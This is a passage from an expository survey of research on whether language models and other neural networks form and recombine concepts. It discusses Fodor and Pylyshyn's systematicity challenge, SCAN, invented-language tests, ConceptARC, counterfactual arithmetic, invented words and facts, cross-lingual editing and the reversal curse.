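For part of its training, then, this network had both memorised the answers and learned to add. Anyone testing it only on new sums would have missed the general method, because the memorised answers were interfering with it. Familiar sums alone would not have shown whether the network was recalling answers or adding. A language model that gives "cold" as the opposite of "hot" could likewise be using a memorised pair, a function vector for English questions and an abstract representation of opposites, all at once. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that researchers should stop asking for a yes-or-no verdict on whether models understand. Researchers can still test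 how much each mechanism contributes to a particular answer by disabling the mechanisms one at a time and in combination.

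## Tests by new combinations and unfamiliar rules

A network can give the opposite of "hot" from memory without being able to find opposites in general. It can't have memorised the answer to a question that combines familiar parts in a way nobody has written down, or that depends on a rule someone has just made up, so these questions come closest to testing free recombination. Researchers began asking neural networks such questions largely because of an argument that networks could not account for this ability.

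### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks leave a basic fact about thought unexplained. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Abilities to think come in families. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is a psychological law and not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
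3. A classical architecture, which works on symbols as an ordinary computer program does, can explain it. The two thoughts contain the same symbols in different places, and the processes that handle thoughts respond to the arrangement. A mind that can build one thought can therefore build the other.
4. The units of a neural network only excite or inhibit one another. A unit that stands for "John loves Mary" has no part that stands for John, so an engineer could just as easily build a network that represents this thought but not the other.
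5. Someone might build a network whose states do have parts and whose processes respond to their arrangement. But that would be a classical architecture made of artificial neurons, and the classical theory would still do the explaining.

The first premise resembles the generality constraint, except that Evans was saying what thought requires, while Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing how minds work. Daniel Dennett doubted their description because he thought an animal might well think that a lion wants to eat it without being able to think that it wants to eat the lion.

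Other critics questioned whether symbols explain systematicity. A programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Symbols make systematic abilities easy to build but don't guarantee them, so the classical theory must also explain why minds ended up with a systematic program.

Paul Smolensky challenged the fourth premise by showing how a pattern of activity could have structure. If a network simply adds its vectors for John, Mary and loving, it gets the same total for both thoughts. Smolensky multiplied each vector by another that stands for its role:

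John loves Mary: **j** ⊗ **agent** + **m** ⊗ **patient**

Mary loves John: **m** ⊗ **agent** + **j** ⊗ **patient**

The verb adds the same term to both sums, so it is left out here. If **j** and **agent** are both (1, 0), and **m** and **patient** are both (0, 1), the first sum is a grid of numbers with rows 1 0 and 0 1, and the second has rows 0 1 and 1 0. Multiplying the first grid by **agent** gives (1, 0), the vector for John, so the network can recover who does the loving.

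Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that when such a network represents the whole thought, the vector for John isn't actually present and so can't cause anything. That year David Chalmers trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones by working directly on compressed representations, without extracting the words first. So a process can respond to structure even when the parts don't appear separately.

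Language models may do something similar to what Smolensky proposed. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study in which Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that models add a kind of label to the vectors for a thing and its properties to mark that they belong together. Philosophers still disagree about whether this amounts to a classical architecture, but the finding makes the fourth premise doubtful as a claim about what networks can learn.

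### SCAN and training on many small languages

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands that a network must turn into sequences of actions. Take the command "jump left twice after walk":

- "jump left" means TURN-LEFT JUMP;
- "twice" repeats this, giving TURN-LEFT JUMP TURN-LEFT JUMP;
- "after walk" puts walking first, so the answer is WALK TURN-LEFT JUMP TURN-LEFT JUMP.

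Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads one word at a time. When they held back a random fifth of the commands from training, the best network got 99.8% of them right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, along with all sorts of commands for walking, running and looking. Someone who has learned "walk left twice" and "jump" should understand "jump left twice", but the best network got only about 1% of such commands right.

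When the researchers treated "turn left" in the same way, accuracy was about 90%. The action TURN-LEFT also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had produced it in many positions during training, but had produced JUMP only on its own. Success therefore depended on where an action had appeared in the training answers, which is a surface feature.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, handle new words in familiar structures much better than new structures. Millière and Buckner report near-perfect scores on artificial tests with new words, but almost complete failure when a standard transformer had to produce structures absent from its training, such as more deeply nested phrases. Some of these failures came from accidental links in the tests between a structure and its position in the answer. Performance improved significantly when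 researchers removed those links.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a training method called meta-learning for compositionality, which they used to train a transformer on a long series of tiny artificial languages. In each language, the network saw a few commands with their answers and had to work out the answers to new commands. The same made-up word meant different things in different languages, so memorising its meaning was useless. On a language new to both, people gave the correct answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, but this is weak evidence of similarity because the researchers had put such mistakes into its training. On SCAN, it solved the "jump" problem with an error rate below 1% but failed completely on commands that required longer answers than any in its training.

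Critics don't accept that this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that the two never denied that some network could have compositional abilities. A training method that reliably produced these abilities would contradict their argument, but the network still failed on several simple examples. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports failures on commands like those in training, on commands where arbitrary details such as the choice of symbols had changed, and on different grammars. It also objects that Lake and Baroni don't explain how their method guarantees systematicity. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) similarly argues that these networks recombine parts without truly composing them.

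A guarantee is too much to ask, since symbols don't provide one either, and the people in the experiment were wrong about a fifth of the time. The sensitivity to arbitrary symbols is more damaging. If "dax" means red and "wif" means green, swapping the two words throughout the language changes nothing important, so a learner that had grasped the rules should do equally well after the swap.

Large language models could meanwhile solve SCAN without special training. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google used 14 solved examples to show a version of GPT-3 how to split a long command into shorter ones. It got at least 99% of the commands right, including those with longer answers, compared with 16% when given ordinary examples of step-by-step reasoning. But the examples supplied much of the structure, and SCAN had been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training.

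### Four tests of Fodor's conditions

Correct answers don't show whether a network built them from reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could "implement a classical architecture", but they didn't say how to recognise one that did. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) pointed this out in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* and devised four tests based on conditions that Fodor set out in 1998.

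Lovering and Pavlick tested five image networks on pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes with made-up names. Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two kinds of edge (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, consisted of ovals with clean edges in a horizontal row. A network could learn 18 unrelated classes or build them all from eight reusable concepts. Three of the networks had already trained on large collections of pictures, and for two of these the pictures had captions. The remaining two networks learned only from the new images.

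| Test | What the network had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Change its label when the relevant feature of the picture changed, and not otherwise | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
| Reusable | Represent "vertical" similarly enough in ovals and rectangles that a probe trained on some classes worked on others | Mostly passed |
| Modular | Keep the information about shape and edge when the researchers removed the information about layout | Mostly passed |
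| Causal | Stop telling layouts apart when the researchers removed the information about layout | All five failed |

In the reuse test, a probe that learned "vertical" from a single class was right about 75% of the time on other classes, compared with 33% for guessing. It did better after training on 15 classes. In a harder version of the grounding test, 99% of the training pictures in each class had the same colour. The pretrained networks were still right about 75% of the time when the colours no longer matched, compared with 5.6% for guessing. So they had learned something about shape and layout even when colour was an almost perfect cue.

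Passing the modular test but failing the causal one seems paradoxical. After the researchers removed whatever allowed a probe to read the layout, the classifier that named the pictures could still tell layouts apart. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "oval" and "horizontal" separately but also represent the whole combination, and use only the combined representation to choose the name. If so, its reusable parts would play no direct role in its answers, much like the invariant attention heads that Opiełka and colleagues later found in language models.

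The removal method may instead be at fault. It deletes the direction in the activations that best separates one layout from another, but the same information may also exist in other directions or in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Deleting more directions damaged everything, including shape and edge.

Lovering and Pavlick also looked for a causal connection across layers. If the network first identified the parts and then combined them, mistaking an oval for a rectangle should lead it to give the name for the rectangle class. Probes could detect the parts in earlier layers than the whole, and the overall error rates were about what this explanation predicts. But the probes and the classifier usually made their mistakes on different pictures, except near the final layer. Both could have been giving random answers on the difficult pictures, so this result is also inconclusive.

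None of the four tests covers Fodor and Pylyshyn's hardest case, pairs such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", which differ only in which part plays which role. A combination like "oval, horizontal and clean", by contrast, is the same in any order.

### Languages described but never shown

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested order and role together with many other rules. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues set out to refute a strong version of this idea, the claim that facts such as how often words occur together explain everything a model writes.

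In one study, researchers described the rules of fictional languages in English and asked models to write or translate sentences, without showing them any complete sample output. The correct answers would be very improbable in ordinary text. Most rules were worded in three ways. For each rule, the researchers collected 50 outputs from each of five models: GPT-4o, OLMo 2 32B, Llama 3 70B without fine-tuning, and Qwen3 32B with and without reasoning, which they counted as two models. The paper's text names GPT-4o, but its table of model details lists the older GPT-4. None of these models was among the strongest by 2026.

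The hardest language consists of digits and punctuation. Zero is the space between words, 8 is "cat", 3 is a pronoun and 7 is a male parent. Adding 5 makes a pronoun or parent female, but makes a verb past tense. The possessive is 4 for pronouns and 6 for other words. The verb "to be" is 9, an exclamation mark adds happiness to it, a hash sign adds sadness, and a dash ends the sentence. The models had to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The first sentence works out like this:

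| Her | mother's | cat | was happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 354 | 756 | 8 | 95! |

With zeros between the words and a dash at the end, it becomes 354075608095!-, and the second sentence becomes 3408607095#-.

With reasoning on, Qwen3 got both sentences exactly right in four of its 50 outputs. In at least three others, it marked "his" correctly and its only mistake was leaving out the 4 in "her". English uses "her" as both an object and a possessive, while "his" is nearly always possessive. The other models never matched the answer. GPT-4o and Qwen3 without reasoning came closer to it than random strings did, but OLMo and Llama didn't do so reliably.

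A second language used letters, and the models had to translate into it from another invented language. The ending -qw marked the past tense in one and the future in the other, so copying it would give the wrong tense. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did, but this is a low standard because the original sentence already shared the name Mary and the verb roots with the correct translation. At least three of Llama's outputs simply repeated the original. The instructions also contained one complete word of the target language, to illustrate how it expresses family relationships.

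The other tasks asked for stories. In one, the models read a list of rare letter pairs such as QX and ZJ. When GPT-4o was asked to write in a language made of these pairs, a median of 57% of the letter pairs in its output came from the list. When it was given the same list but asked for an English story, the figure was 0.2%, so seeing the list was not enough to make it repeat the pairs. Llama's two sets of stories did not reliably differ. This task is a weak test of meaning, though, because a system could pass it by copying the list unless it saw the words "in English", and nobody checked whether the strings of letters told a story.

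In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every clause. They tended to add a verb very similar to the original, with a median similarity of 0.90 on a scale where 1 means that the two verbs' vectors point in the same direction. When the models were told that the verbs must not be closely related, the median fell to 0.20. Similarity fell for all five models, so they responded to a relation between meanings, or at least between patterns of use.

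### From following a rule to having a concept

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form "meaning-mediated abstractions", representations of the instructions' meaning that go beyond familiar word patterns. The digit language is good evidence for this. The correct answer has 26 characters, so random typing would essentially never produce it. They also used a program that predicts the next token from exact sequences in eight large collections of text. In 11 of 12 trials, no collection made any piece of the right answer the most likely continuation. In the other trial, the pieces were out of order.

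The abstractions needn't include the concept of a cat, however. A short computer program could replace "cat" with 8 and add a 6 for the possessive without representing animals. To succeed, Qwen3 had to understand the instructions about substitution and order, and know that a mother is a female parent and that happiness is a positive emotion. Its success is evidence that it has concepts such as possession and grasps some of the inferential role of "mother", but it provides hardly any evidence about whether it has the concept of a cat.

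The experiment also had only one item for each translation rule. The 50 outputs were 50 attempts at the same two sentences, so they don't show whether Qwen3 could translate others. A contrast pair would be a better test. "Her cat's mother was happy" should translate to 354086075095!-, and a model that had grasped the possessive would get both this and the original right.

Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, which requires only one convincing success and leaves open how often a model succeeds. One success is enough to refute the claim that models can never go beyond surface patterns, but it isn't enough to show that a model meets Evans's constraint, which concerns everything a thinker can do with a concept. The failures don't show that the concepts were missing, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model might represent a rule correctly but have trouble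 producing such unusual text.

Earlier research found that models have difficulty producing unusual answers even when the rule stays the same. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. They later found that o1, an early reasoning model, did much better but showed the same tendency, with scores ranging from 92% on the most probable messages to 47% on the least. A model with a general procedure for shifting letters should do equally well on probable and improbable sentences.

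### One concept in many settings

A fence, an entrance exam and an import tariff are all barriers. Odouard and Mitchell argued in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) that a system understands a concept only if it can use it in contexts as varied as these. They proposed choosing a concept and testing a system on many different forms of it, instead of on a random sample of problems like those in its training.

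Odouard and Mitchell tried this with RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver picks the missing ninth picture of a grid. RAVEN's wrong options were altered copies of the right one, so networks that saw only the options could score over 90%. To avoid this well-known shortcut, Odouard and Mitchell chose two networks that judged each option separately. The networks scored 73% and 89% on ordinary puzzles. On new puzzles about sameness, such as those where the inner and outer shapes had to match, they scored 49% and 62%. On puzzles about progression, such as a steadily growing number of objects, they scored 44% and 68%.

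Odouard and Mitchell designed the new puzzles to be easy for people but hadn't yet tested people on them, so some of the decline could be because the puzzles were harder. ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023, includes human results for comparison. It contains 160 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside" and "above and below". In each puzzle, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to new grids. People got about 91% right, while GPT-4 got about 33% even with detailed instructions.

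Models have since improved a great deal. In 2025 Mitchell's group found that OpenAI's o3 matched or exceeded human accuracy on ConceptARC when given the grids as text. On the original ARC puzzles, which are similar, the winner of a 2020 competition solved 21% of a hidden set, and in December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro solved about 90% of a comparable set.

Mitchell's group also asked o3 and other models to state the rule they had used. The models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did, even when the models' answers were right. Some rules relied on accidental features, such as the numbers that stood for colours in the text. The models' answers were much worse with pictures instead of text, but they sometimes stated the right rule and failed to draw the grid. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated their grasp of the concepts with text and underestimated it with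 pictures. The stated rules are also imperfect evidence, because a model may misdescribe how it reached its answer.

### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

Counterfactual tasks keep the procedure the same but change an assumption that holds in nearly all the training text. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, the same numerals stand for 25 and 56, and their sum, 81, is written 100. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models 11 tasks of this kind, including arithmetic in other bases and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models generally did better than chance but much worse than on the standard versions. The researchers also asked separate questions to check whether the models understood the changed assumption.

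In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and GPT models on puzzles about sequences of letters, such as "If 'a b c d' becomes 'a b c e', what should 'i j k l' become?" When they shuffled the alphabet and showed the new order, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did worse. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models might be bad at counting positions in an unfamiliar list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. The original failures were therefore probably not due to lacking the concept of "next".

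GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, makes smaller changes. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions of the test, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But some variation is inevitable with 100 questions. A model that is right 80% of the time has a standard deviation of up to

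√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points,

so scores anywhere from 72% to 88% would be unsurprising. A consistently higher score on the original problems would be better evidence of memorisation. Several small models showed one, but GPT-4o scored almost the same on both.

Adding irrelevant information had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, which makes 190. The altered version added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted them. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 for o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the study. Someone who understands counting should realise that small kiwis count too, even though pupils may also assume that a teacher wouldn't mention them without a reason.

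These results don't show the limits of later models. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Changing the names and numbers in a school problem would hardly affect such a model's accuracy. However, solving a new problem is a different ability from noticing a small change in a familiar one, and most of the frontier models in the 2025 programming experiment failed to adapt to such changes.

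### How to establish that a problem is new

Training texts run to trillions of words, so researchers can rarely be sure that a model hasn't seen a problem before. They can sometimes rule this out by counting the possible problems. There are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, so a model may have seen them all. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to add two ten-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain, so a model that reliably adds random pairs must be using some procedure.

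But a problem with new words or numbers may still have a familiar pattern. Millière and Buckner distinguish interpolation, in which a system handles cases similar to its training examples, from extrapolation to cases unlike any of them. Sceptics say that language models only interpolate. Whether a case counts as similar, however, depends on how similarity is measured. The wording of the kiwi problem is new, but its arithmetic is very similar to that of thousands of other problems. Likewise, nobody had written a language in which 8 means "cat" and 5 marks both females and the past, but the internet has many codes and puzzles in which digits stand for words.

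Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight collections of training text for 19 phrases from their instructions and answers. They found only one, a paraphrase of the rule about zero, in a few documents about unrelated subjects such as embroidery files. This makes it very unlikely that those collections contained the exact task. But a phrase search can't find the same idea in different words, and the developers of GPT-4o and Qwen3 haven't published their training data. The researchers also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to recall part of one of their rules weeks after they first tried it out, so testing a rule may make it less new.

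If a test was published after a model was trained, its questions are unlikely to have been in the training data. The Olympiad problems were new in this sense, although people who write such problems draw on a shared stock of methods. The most reliable approach is to control the training, as Lake and Baroni did when they trained their networks on "jump" only by itself, so they knew exactly which combinations were missing. Nobody can do this with a finished commercial model, and the results from small networks may not apply to large ones.

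Anyone can search OLMo's training text, because its developers publish it, but OLMo showed no clear ability to use the digit language. Qwen3 did, but outsiders can't examine the text it was trained on. To find out how far such a success goes beyond a model's training, researchers would need a model that can solve the problem and whose training text they can check.

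## Tests by newly taught words and facts

Researchers who can't search a model's training text can teach the model something they have just made up. If they define an invented word only in English, the model can't have memorised a French sentence that contains it. A correct answer in French must come from the English definition and what the model had already learned of both languages. The same reasoning applies to an invented fact taught in only one wording.

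There are four main ways to teach a model something new, and they test different things:

- **In the prompt.** The definition or fact appears in the text before the question. The weights don't change, so this tests what the model can do with new information while it is in view.
- **By a new embedding.** Researchers add one token to the vocabulary and train only its vector. Whatever the model does with the new word relies on abilities it already had.
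- **By fine-tuning.** Training on the new material changes weights throughout the network. This tests whether a fact learned in one form becomes available in others.
- **By editing.** Researchers alter selected weights so that the model answers one question differently. This tests whether its answers in other wordings and languages depend on the same weights.

### An invented word

Suppose testers tell a model, in English only, "If you borrow something and break it, it becomes a trelp." They could then ask these questions:

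| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Ben lent Ana a lamp and she smashed it. Is it a trelp? | Yes |
| French | Ben a prêté une lampe à Ana, qui l'a cassée. Est-ce un trelp ? | Yes |
| Contrast pair | Ana broke the lamp she had borrowed from Ben. Is it a trelp? | Yes |
| | Ana broke the lamp she had lent to Ben. Is it a trelp? | No |
| Inference | Ana has a trelp that she broke herself. Did she own it when she broke it? | No |

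Different patterns of answers would suggest different explanations:

| Paraphrase | French | Contrast pair | Inference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The model has learned to use the word, and has the concepts of borrowing and breaking |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | It can use the word in English, but can't connect it with French or didn't understand the French |
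| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | It says "yes" whenever lending and breaking occur together |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | It can identify trelps but draws no conclusions from the word |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | It has learned at most to repeat the definition |

Testers should also ask each question without the new word, for example whether the person who broke the lamp had borrowed it. If the model fails that question in French, its problem isn't with "trelp". Testers need many invented words, since a model could pass a handful of yes-or-no questions by luck.

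"Trelp" is an easy case because one sentence gives its whole meaning. Nobody has a definition like that for "dog", and people learn most words from examples of their use.

### Teaching a word by training one vector

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught Gemma 3 4B new words by example. They put a new word in the gap in "Give me a … answer", added this request to ordinary questions, and supplied replies that all had some property, such as being one sentence long. Training on 2,100 examples changed only the new word's vector. They did this for seven properties and tested each word on 100 other questions.

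Gemma's replies normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training replies for the one-sentence word averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, and all seven words averaged 92%.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant. It said the word for wrong answers meant "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, they replaced each word in the prompt with its description. Longer descriptions, which Gemini 2.5 Flash compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. The examples had taught Gemma only to respond to the words and had never explained them, so its ability to describe them is good evidence that their vectors connected with meanings it already represented.

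Gemma's synonyms were less reliable. Even the best synonym for each word closed only 39% of the gap on average. One word made Gemma use "like" far more often, but the synonyms Gemma offered for it, "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", had almost no such effect. The researchers had initialized that word's vector to the vector for "single", so the synonyms seem to reflect the starting point rather than the training.

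Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a newly taught word for one-sentence answers, and asking it for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An English speaker wouldn't take "lack" to mean "brief", so a model may respond consistently to a word without associating it with the concept that people do.

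Sastre and Rosá (2026) did the reverse in *Concept Tokens*, teaching words by definition and testing whether the model could act on them. They kept Llama 3.1 8B frozen and trained one vector on eight definitions of recasting, a technique in which a language teacher corrects a pupil by casually repeating the sentence in its correct form. They then gave the model 306 answers based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained mistakes. The table shows how often it recast them.

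| Instruction | Answers with mistakes | Answers without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None about correction | 23.3% | 7.7% |
| Use the new word's technique | 62.3% | 40.7% |
| Use "recasting" | 16.7% | 41.8% |
| Use "recasting", with all eight definitions in the prompt | 94.0% | 82.4% |

The new word clearly had an effect. But a correct answer needs no recasting, so the difference between the two columns shows how well Llama could tell when to recast. That difference grew only from 16 points to 22, and it was 12 points with the definitions in the prompt. Llama had mostly learned to repeat what the pupil said, and was much worse at judging when to do so.

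A second experiment used a word defined as "hallucinations", the false statements that models make up. Telling Llama not to produce them reduced its invented answers to factual questions from 28.7% to 21.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%. Llama had become more cautious but no better at recognising false answers.

Sastre and Rosá also trained one vector on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about an invented Austral Tower in Montevideo. With the Eiffel Tower vector, Llama answered questions about the tower accurately. With the Austral Tower vector, it could write jokes about a famous tower in Montevideo and draw analogies with it, but it often made up names, dates and heights. This informal test, which used ten prompts, suggests that a single vector can pick out a concept the model already has, or place a new thing in roughly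 the right category, but can't hold a detailed conception of the new thing.

### Facts taught in one language

If English and French answers depend on the same stored fact, changing that fact in English should also change the French answer. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tested this in 13 languages with CLIKE, the dataset that Diskind and colleagues later used to measure recall. They edited BLOOM-7B, Qwen-7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, all released in 2022 or 2023. For each language, they chose 500 facts that a model recalled correctly, then changed its weights so that it gave a false answer, such as a different city of birth.

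The false answers spread to fewer languages than the true ones had. Llama 2 gave the true answer in 2.55 languages on average, but an edit took effect in only 1.58, including the language of the edit. Script made a large difference. When BLOOM gave the true answer in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36% of the time, but only 8.4% of successful edits carried over between such languages. Mistral's edits carried over 37.6% of the time between languages with the same script.

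An edit that carries over to another language is better evidence that the two languages share a stored fact than a failed transfer is that they store it separately. When transfer fails, the edit may have created a new route from the English question to the false answer and left a shared fact untouched. Even when transfer succeeds, the edit may be attached to the spelling of the name, since "Bach" and "Leipzig" look the same in English and French. Russian is a stricter test because the model would have to recognise the name in another script and write the false answer in it.

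Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided editing by controlling the original training. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and trained models from scratch on two languages. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varied wordings. They then fitted the equation

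accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of appearances in languages A and B. The ratio β_B / β_A measures how much one appearance in B helps the model answer in A, compared with one in A itself.

Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million weights, so 1,000 appearances in one language helped about as much as nine in the other. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 7 billion weights.

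Arabic and English differ in many ways, so Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to their tokens. Almost nothing the models learned in one copy carried over to the other, even with 7 billion weights. The two sets of word vectors were arranged similarly enough that a linear transformation could roughly line them up, much as Conneau's method lines up English and Spanish, but the network hadn't matched the twin tokens itself. Two vocabularies can therefore have similar structure inside one model without the model being able to use in one what it learned in the other.

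When the researchers replaced each Arabic word with an English counterpart, keeping the Arabic word order, the ratio rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary, the ratio was 3.0%, so the larger increase required the languages to share tokens with matching meanings.

These results may be compatible with the shared representations that Dumas and colleagues found for words such as "book", because "book" and its translations appear constantly in training, whereas Cultramive appeared at most a thousand times per language. A model could have one concept of a bicycle and still be in Pierre's position about Cultramive, with separate information under its English and Arabic names. The models were also small by current standards, and the English–Arabic ratio rose with model size.

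### The reversal curse

A fact can also fail to carry over within one language. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When asked who had directed the film, the models almost never gave her name. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. Given a celebrity, it named the parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

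Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse and summarized it as models trained on "A is B" failing to learn "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this summary can mislead, because reversing a true statement can make it false. For example, "Rex is a dog" doesn't imply that any given dog is Rex. A fair test needs a relation with an inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of".

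One proposed cause, described in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), is that a network learning to predict B after A adjusts how it processes A. B isn't yet in the text the network is reading, so the training doesn't teach it to predict A from B.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the order of the names separately from the meaning of the relation. They trained small GPT-2-style models on invented families. After "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" needs the inverse relation but keeps the names in order. "Who is the father of B?" repeats the original relation but reverses the names. With 2,000 training families, the best accuracy was above 95% on questions that kept the order and about 50% on reversed-order questions about people. Reversing the order had a similar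 effect with symmetric relations such as friendship, where there is no inverse to work out. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the order of the names rather than a poor grasp of relations.

The evidence that order matters is strong, but the high score is weaker evidence that the models understood "father" and "son". A model could answer "Who is the son of A?" correctly by giving the name that usually follows A's. When a prompt stated a fact about new people and the models had to complete its inverse, those trained on 2,000 families almost always failed, while those trained on 10,000 succeeded 95% of the time. But each prompt contained few names, so the models may sometimes have succeeded just by matching them up.

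Later training methods reduce the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of training data and raised the success rate of a model with 1 billion weights on reversals from near zero to 50%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each fact and trained models to fill them in. Gemma 3 4B then got 45.0% of the reversed celebrity facts right, and BERT-Large got 86.4%. Both scored 0% if the training never hid the name that answered the reversed question. The models had to be trained to predict that name and didn't infer the reverse from the original fact.

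Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' activations for a fact and its reverse. The activations were far apart, and a probe found no distinctive step from one to the other. The researchers suggest that the models store the two separately. However, they took the activations when the model was about to name a film in one case and a director in the other. Those activations would differ even if both answers came from one stored fact. Editing the fact in one direction and checking the answer in the other would be a better test.

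### Failing after training but succeeding in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts by putting them in the prompt and by fine-tuning. When the facts about celebrities were in the prompt, the model answered almost all the reversed questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although random guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%. It always chose names that had been answers during training, so its score may understate what it had learned.

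The advantage of the prompt was smaller for nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and moderate for an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, in which "gruds" stood for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals in this hierarchy, perhaps because related facts provided clues. Neither method worked well when the model had learned only which larger category a category belonged to.

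If Gemini can reverse "more dangerous than" when the facts are in the prompt, its failure to do so after fine-tuning is very weak evidence that it lacks that relation. The more likely cause is how fine-tuning stores new facts. People with severe amnesia can follow an explanation of "trelp" and forget it within minutes, but this doesn't show that they lack the concept of borrowing.

A model that can use "trelp" only while the definition is in the prompt has shown that it can form the concept, but not that it retains it. A fine-tuned model has retained something, but if it can name Barrington's film when given her name and never name her when given the film, its representation of her is much less reusable than a concept should be.

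Gemini could largely correct this by training on sentences it wrote itself. Lampinen and colleagues put the facts in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, and then fine-tuned it on the results. It then often did better than when it only had the facts in its prompt. The extra sentences came from inferences it could already make, so it had the necessary concepts before it was trained on them. But once a model has been trained on reversals, they no longer test whether it can use a fact in a form it wasn't taught.

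Teaching in the prompt doesn't always work better than training. Hewitt and colleagues found that Gemma learned their new words far less well from ten examples in the prompt than from a trained vector, though the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro learned well from the prompt. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the better method depended on the number of families in the training text. Models trained on 2,000 families could answer questions about people in that text but not about new people in a prompt. With more families, the models learned to handle new people, but at 200,000 families they got fewer than 5% of the inferences about people in their training text right, probably because they couldn't remember them all.

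## Whether a model applies the concepts it can define

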